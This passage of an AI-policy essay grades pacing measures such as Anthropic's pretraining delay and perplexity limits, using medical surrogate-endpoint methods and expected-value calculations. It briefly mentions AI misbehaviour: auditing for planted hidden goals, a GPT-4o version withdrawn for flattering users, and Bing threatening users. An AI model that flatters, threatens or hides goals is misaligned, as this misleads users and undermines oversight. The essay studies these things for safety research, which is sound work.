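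The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how much this would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026) reports a median answer of two to three days in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The gap exists mainly because Anthropic did not stop its research. During the six weeks, its staff and existing models can keep looking for better methods to use in the next training run. That run will start later but may produce a better model than one begun in November, so the company loses far less than six weeks of progress.

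Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. He wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates assume that companies keep to these waits throughout the period when AI takes over AI research.

| Measure | Announced length | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|---|
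| Postpone one pretraining run | 6 weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Wait before using each new model for research | 14 days | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait longer before using each new model | 60–90 days | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same milestones |

The 14-day wait gains several times as much time as the six-week delay because it applies again to every new model and slows the research itself. Ranking the two measures by announced length would therefore put them in the wrong order. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, obtained similar results: a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. But they used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their agreement is little evidence that the model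 is right.

### Could the delay lower the risk in other ways?

Extra time is itself only a marker of lower risk. Gould and Bostock quote an earlier essay in which Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If a year's delay cut the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and shorter delays helped in proportion, three days would cut it by about 0.04 points. Such a short delay also limits the harm from less careful companies possibly overtaking Anthropic, because they would gain only a few days on it. If Lifland's estimate is roughly right, the case for the delay has to rest on something other than extra time.

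Security is the most promising candidate. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the protection could last long after the delay ends. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a US slowdown could also hold back Chinese companies, which would have weaker models to steal or to copy by training on their outputs. The calendar delay might matter more for this effect, because nobody can copy a model that Anthropic has not trained.

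Anthropic's example might also influence other companies. Amodei says that recruits often choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that rivals become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits tell them so. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. OpenAI might have done so without Anthropic's example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set this example, and that its racing encourages others to race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

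The delay could do harm if lawmakers took it as proof that companies can restrain themselves. A small measure that replaced a large one could leave everyone worse off, even if it helped slightly on its own. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour instead of stopping. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI research. One signatory warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse."

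Anthropic may not have given anything up. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a reader asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would be using its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be risky because an employee might expose it. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would otherwise have done in December.

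The six-week delay belongs at level 4 of the four-level scale for drug endpoints, because it shows only that Anthropic changed its schedule. *The use of validated and nonvalidated surrogate endpoints* presents that scale alongside Weir and Taylor's description of the three grades of evidence that health-care payers use. The delay would get the payers' lowest grade, which is for markers supported only by a plausible mechanism. The next grade requires observational evidence, such as a record of past delays followed by better security or fewer serious incidents. A measure of how hard the model weights are to steal would be a better marker than the length of the delay, because it is closer to the delay's purpose.

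### A procedure for grading policy claims

Strategists could ask similar questions about any policy. The procedure below is extrapolated from the medical methods, and its running example is a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A lower perplexity usually means a more capable model. Developers would not go below the limits until they could better understand and monitor AI.

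1. Name the true endpoint and the alternative. The claim should be that a catastrophe by some stated date is less likely with the agreement than without it. It isn't enough for forecasters to become more optimistic when developers sign. As with the hypothetical law that passed mostly in cooperative worlds, the signing might only reveal that developers were already willing to cooperate.
2. Draw the routes from the policy to the endpoint, including harmful ones. The hope is that models stay weaker for some months, researchers use the time to improve monitoring, and later models are safer as a result. But developers who have not signed might catch up. Those who have might stockpile chips and new methods, then make a sudden leap when the limit ends.
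3. Ask what the marker misses. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity does not reflect advances made outside pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could cheat, for example by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit. Strategists should also ask who might take more risk because the marker looks good.
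4. Look for earlier cases of the same kind of intervention, and count the failures as well as the successes. Limits on car emissions are one precedent for a limit on a measured quantity. Volkswagen met them with software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* recounts. A single case can't show how often such limits fail, but it does show one way that they can.
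5. State what would reverse the sign. Supporters should say which harm worries them most, and how likely or how large it would have to be for them to oppose the policy.
6. Fix a later check before the policy starts. Supporters should choose a date, a measurement, someone independent to make it, and a result that would end the policy. Because the check cannot count catastrophes, it should look at the next step on the route. After six months, for example, outside testers could find out whether models within the perplexity limit had become dangerous anyway.

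The check also needs a deadline, as the long wait for Makena's confirmatory trial showed. Issues in Science and Technology recommends a sunset clause for every major set of AI tests, so that a test lapses unless someone shows that it still measures what it was meant to. Without such a clause, organisations have an incentive to keep improving their scores on a test that no longer does.

The grade should report the quality of the evidence separately from the policy's expected effect. Larsen and colleagues think that perplexity limits would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing AI down. They may be right, but the claim is still at level 4. A government might reasonably adopt a policy on weak evidence if the likely benefit is large and the possible harm small.

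### How likely must harm be to reverse the verdict?

Suppose a strategist has followed the procedure and reached these estimates for a policy.

| Result | Chance | Change in the risk of catastrophe | Chance × change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy helps | 70% | −1 point | −0.7 |
| It has no effect | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| It does harm | 10% | +3 points | +0.3 |
| Expected change | | | −0.4 |

On average the policy cuts the risk by 0.4 percentage points. To find where the sign flips, keep the chance of no effect at 20 percent and call the chance of harm h. The chance of helping is then 0.8 − h, and the expected cut is

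(0.8 − h) × 1 − h × 3 = 0.8 − 4h

The policy's average effect is zero when h, the chance of harm, is 20 percent. Above that, it does more harm than good on average. Yet at 20 percent the policy is still three times as likely to help as to harm, so a strategist who asked only whether it would probably work would approve it. Even if the chance of harm is only 10 percent, the policy does more harm than good on average if the harm is larger than 7 points.

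The inputs are guesses, so the strategist should repeat the calculation with other people's guesses. If experts put the chance of harm anywhere between 5 and 25 percent, the expected effect ranges from a 0.6-point cut in risk to a 0.2-point increase. The grade should then be that nobody knows whether the policy helps. Research on the chance of harm would be most useful, because more evidence that the policy improves its marker would not settle the question.

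A later check can change the answer. If it caught any harm early enough to halve it, from 3 points to 1.5, the expected cut in risk would rise from 0.4 to 0.55 points, and the policy would raise expected risk only if the chance of harm exceeded 32 percent. The check helps only if the government is able and willing to reverse the policy.

### Is a poor measure better than none?

AI safety researchers have debated whether to use a measure before they know it is good. Marks (2025) begins *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* by complaining that alignment researchers cannot easily tell whether their work is succeeding, whereas researchers who make AI systems faster can measure the speed. Marks argues that without a similar measure, alignment researchers cannot tell which projects deserve more investment, newcomers don't know what to work on, and everyone defers to a few prominent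 people who may be wrong.

Marks proposes a way to measure progress in alignment auditing, which checks whether a model has hidden goals or other worrying tendencies. Researchers would plant flaws in test models and let AI "auditing agents" look for them. A new tool would count as progress if it helped the agents find more flaws.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that bad metrics are worse than none because they "actively confuse people". He thinks researchers need new ways of understanding AI and cannot know in advance which metric a new understanding would improve. Physicists after Galileo would not have known which metric to choose either, and if they had set out to improve one, they would have missed most of the discoveries that followed.

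Marks replied that a bad metric is indeed worse than none, but thought that this one could become good with enough work. So they disagree mainly about whether anyone yet understands alignment well enough to choose a measure. Ryan Greenblatt liked the proposal but worried that the test models would be unlike the misaligned systems that matter most. That would be like validating a marker on one class of drug and using it to judge another.

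Marks recognises this danger. At the time, only one high-quality test model existed for open-ended audits, and it had taken 8 to 12 person-months to build. Marks wants auditing agents to look for natural faults as well as planted ones. They could examine released models with known faults, such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users too much. This would properly test the measure, although a model that flatters people is still very different from one that could cause a catastrophe.

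A simple model helps explain how both sides could be right. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth imagines a world whose value is the sum of happiness (x) and beauty (y). Resources are limited, so 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. Only happiness is easy to measure, so people try to maximise it alone.

If x and y both start at 3, the total value is 6. Maximising happiness eventually raises x to about 4.25 and reduces y to zero, so the total falls to about 4.25. If both start at 2, the same process raises the total from 4 to about 4.25, so a poor measure can be better than none for people who start with little.

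The result of pursuing a proxy also depends on when people stop. If happiness and beauty both start at 2, people can raise happiness to 4 without giving up any beauty, for a total of 6. To gain the last quarter-point of happiness, they must give up all the beauty. By extrapolation, auditing researchers could learn a lot from Marks's measure while their tools are crude, but they should trust it less once they are competing for small improvements. Replying to Marks, Fabien Roger similarly argued that a tool that obviously helps a great deal matters far more than one that raises the success rate from 50 to 60 percent.

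### The cost of waiting for proof

Governments face the same question when they write a measure into law. Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which can be a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) defend such thresholds for some purposes. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation.

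Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance about AI risks can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. A computing threshold that wrongly includes a company does far less harm in a registration scheme, where the company only does some extra paperwork, than in a rule that decides which models to ban.

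They also argue that waiting does not guarantee that governments will get the evidence. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. A good record can also be misleading, as the space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded on the tenth. And the tobacco and fossil fuel industries have called for more research to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

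This is a strong case against waiting for proof of harm before requiring companies to report anything. But Casper and colleagues go too far in calling the risk of a registration rule "practically negligible". Beyond the paperwork, companies might make vaguer commitments and officials might relax because a register exists, as in the earlier example of published safety plans. We still need to check whether process rules lead to better evidence.

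The earlier calculation can show when waiting for a study is worthwhile. If the study would reveal for certain whether the policy helps, does nothing or does harm, a government that waited would adopt the policy only if it helped. The expected cut in risk would then be 0.7 points, instead of 0.4 from adopting the policy now. But waiting could lose some of the benefit, for example if dangerous models came out before the policy took effect. Waiting is better only if it loses less than about 43 percent of the benefit, or less than about 21 percent if the government could adopt the policy now and use a later check to halve any harm. Few studies of AI policy would be nearly so conclusive, so the real limits are lower. Waiting makes more sense for a policy that a government could not undo, because a later check would come too late to help.
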